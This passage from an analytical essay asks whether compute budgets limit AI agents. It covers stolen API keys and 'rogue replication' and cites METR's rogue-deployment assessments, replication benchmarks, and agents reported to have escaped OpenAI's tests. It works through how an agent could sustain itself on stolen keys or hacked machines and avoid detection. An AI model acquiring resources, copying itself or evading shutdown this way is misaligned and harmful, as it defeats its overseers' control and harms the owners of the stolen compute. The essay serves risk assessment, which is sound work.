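The operator would have $1 million of compute for one working day and nothing extra for the other 364. Averaged over a year, that is about $2,700 a day, enough for 55 tasks of 10 million tokens every day, but nobody can store tokens for later use. The operator can keep the agents' output, such as software they wrote or a list of weaknesses they found in other companies' systems, which stays useful after the key stops working.

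### Whose limit it becomes

The tokens a thief uses come from a provider's chips or an owner's server, and somebody pays for them. Theft doesn't create compute, so total use still can't exceed what people and companies pay for. One could argue that theft therefore leaves the budget limit in place and only changes whose budget it is.

In some ways the new limit is better than the operator's budget. An account owner can set a lower cap and a provider can set a lower default quota, whereas nobody can shrink a reckless operator's budget. Owners and providers can also learn from each theft. If every account had a tight cap, thefts would be much smaller even if they were just as common.

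But the new limit has nothing to do with the operator. The budget limit seemed desirable because organisations with large budgets usually answer to customers, auditors and regulators. When a bank buys a high quota, those checks apply to the bank's own agents. A thief who takes the bank's key gets the quota without the checks. The thief can also use several victims one after another or all at once, so the total is

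*C* ≤ *M* / *p* + Σ min(*K*ᵢ / *p*, *q*ᵢ*T*ᵢ)

with one term in the sum for each stolen account's balance or cap *K*ᵢ, quota *q*ᵢ and duration of access *T*ᵢ. An owner can reduce only one term. The thief can add more.

"Only moved" fairly describes how the world's compute is distributed, but it is a weak argument for the budget limit as a safety measure. A company sets a spending cap to control its own costs, so the cap will restrain a stranger's agent only by luck.

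### An agent with no operator's help

If an agent obtained all its compute without an operator, *M* would be zero and only the sum in the inequality would remain. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, described a version of this threat in 2024. Air and colleagues call it "rogue replication", in which autonomous agents acquire their own resources and avoid shutdown.

Later tests have tried to measure how close models are to doing this. In 2025 Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on 86 tasks covering four areas: obtaining resources, copying model weights out of a secure system, installing them on new machines and staying there. They concluded that the models weren't yet a credible threat but could already do many of the parts. According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts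 in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. The models attempted each part separately, which is easier than doing them all in order without a mistake.

AI companies have meanwhile given autonomous replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy once listed it as a reason for stricter safeguards. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the thresholds for those safeguards in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release. Models' measured ability to replicate rose over the same period, so these decisions don't show that the danger has fallen.

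For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't make it highly robust. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the agents couldn't hide a large deployment from an active investigation or keep it running through a determined attempt to shut it down. METR let the companies withhold information and withdraw without any announcement, so the assessment wasn't fully independent, though METR stands by its conclusions.

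A rogue deployment on an AI company's own machines would exceed its allotment but not the budget limit. To exceed that limit, the agents would have to move to compute their operator wasn't paying for and keep replacing it.

An agent running on stolen keys would need a steady supply of them. At $11 an hour, it would use about $260 of compute a day, enough to drain 13 keys with $20 of credit each. If each key had a $500 spending cap instead, the agent would need a new one roughly every two days. An agent that could find keys that often could keep running, but each theft would give someone another chance to notice it.

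An agent that copied itself onto hacked machines would need fewer successes. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If each attempt took 30 to 60 minutes, a copy could make 240 to 480 attempts in that time. It would replace itself if one of those attempts succeeded, and the population would grow if more did. In the laboratory, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in about one attempt in three.

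This calculation makes uncontrolled growth look easier than it probably is. It assumes that the copy always has another suitable target, which Air and colleagues consider the likely bottleneck. The ten-day figure comes from a 2024 report on intrusions in general, and the owner of an expensive GPU server may notice much sooner that someone else is using it. Still, the calculation suggests that uncontrolled growth wouldn't require a success rate against real machines anywhere near the laboratory rate. Finding machines and staying unnoticed matter more than the success rate.

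In the spring, METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and developers have since released stronger models. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests in July got further than the small deployments METR had described, but they still depended on OpenAI for inference.
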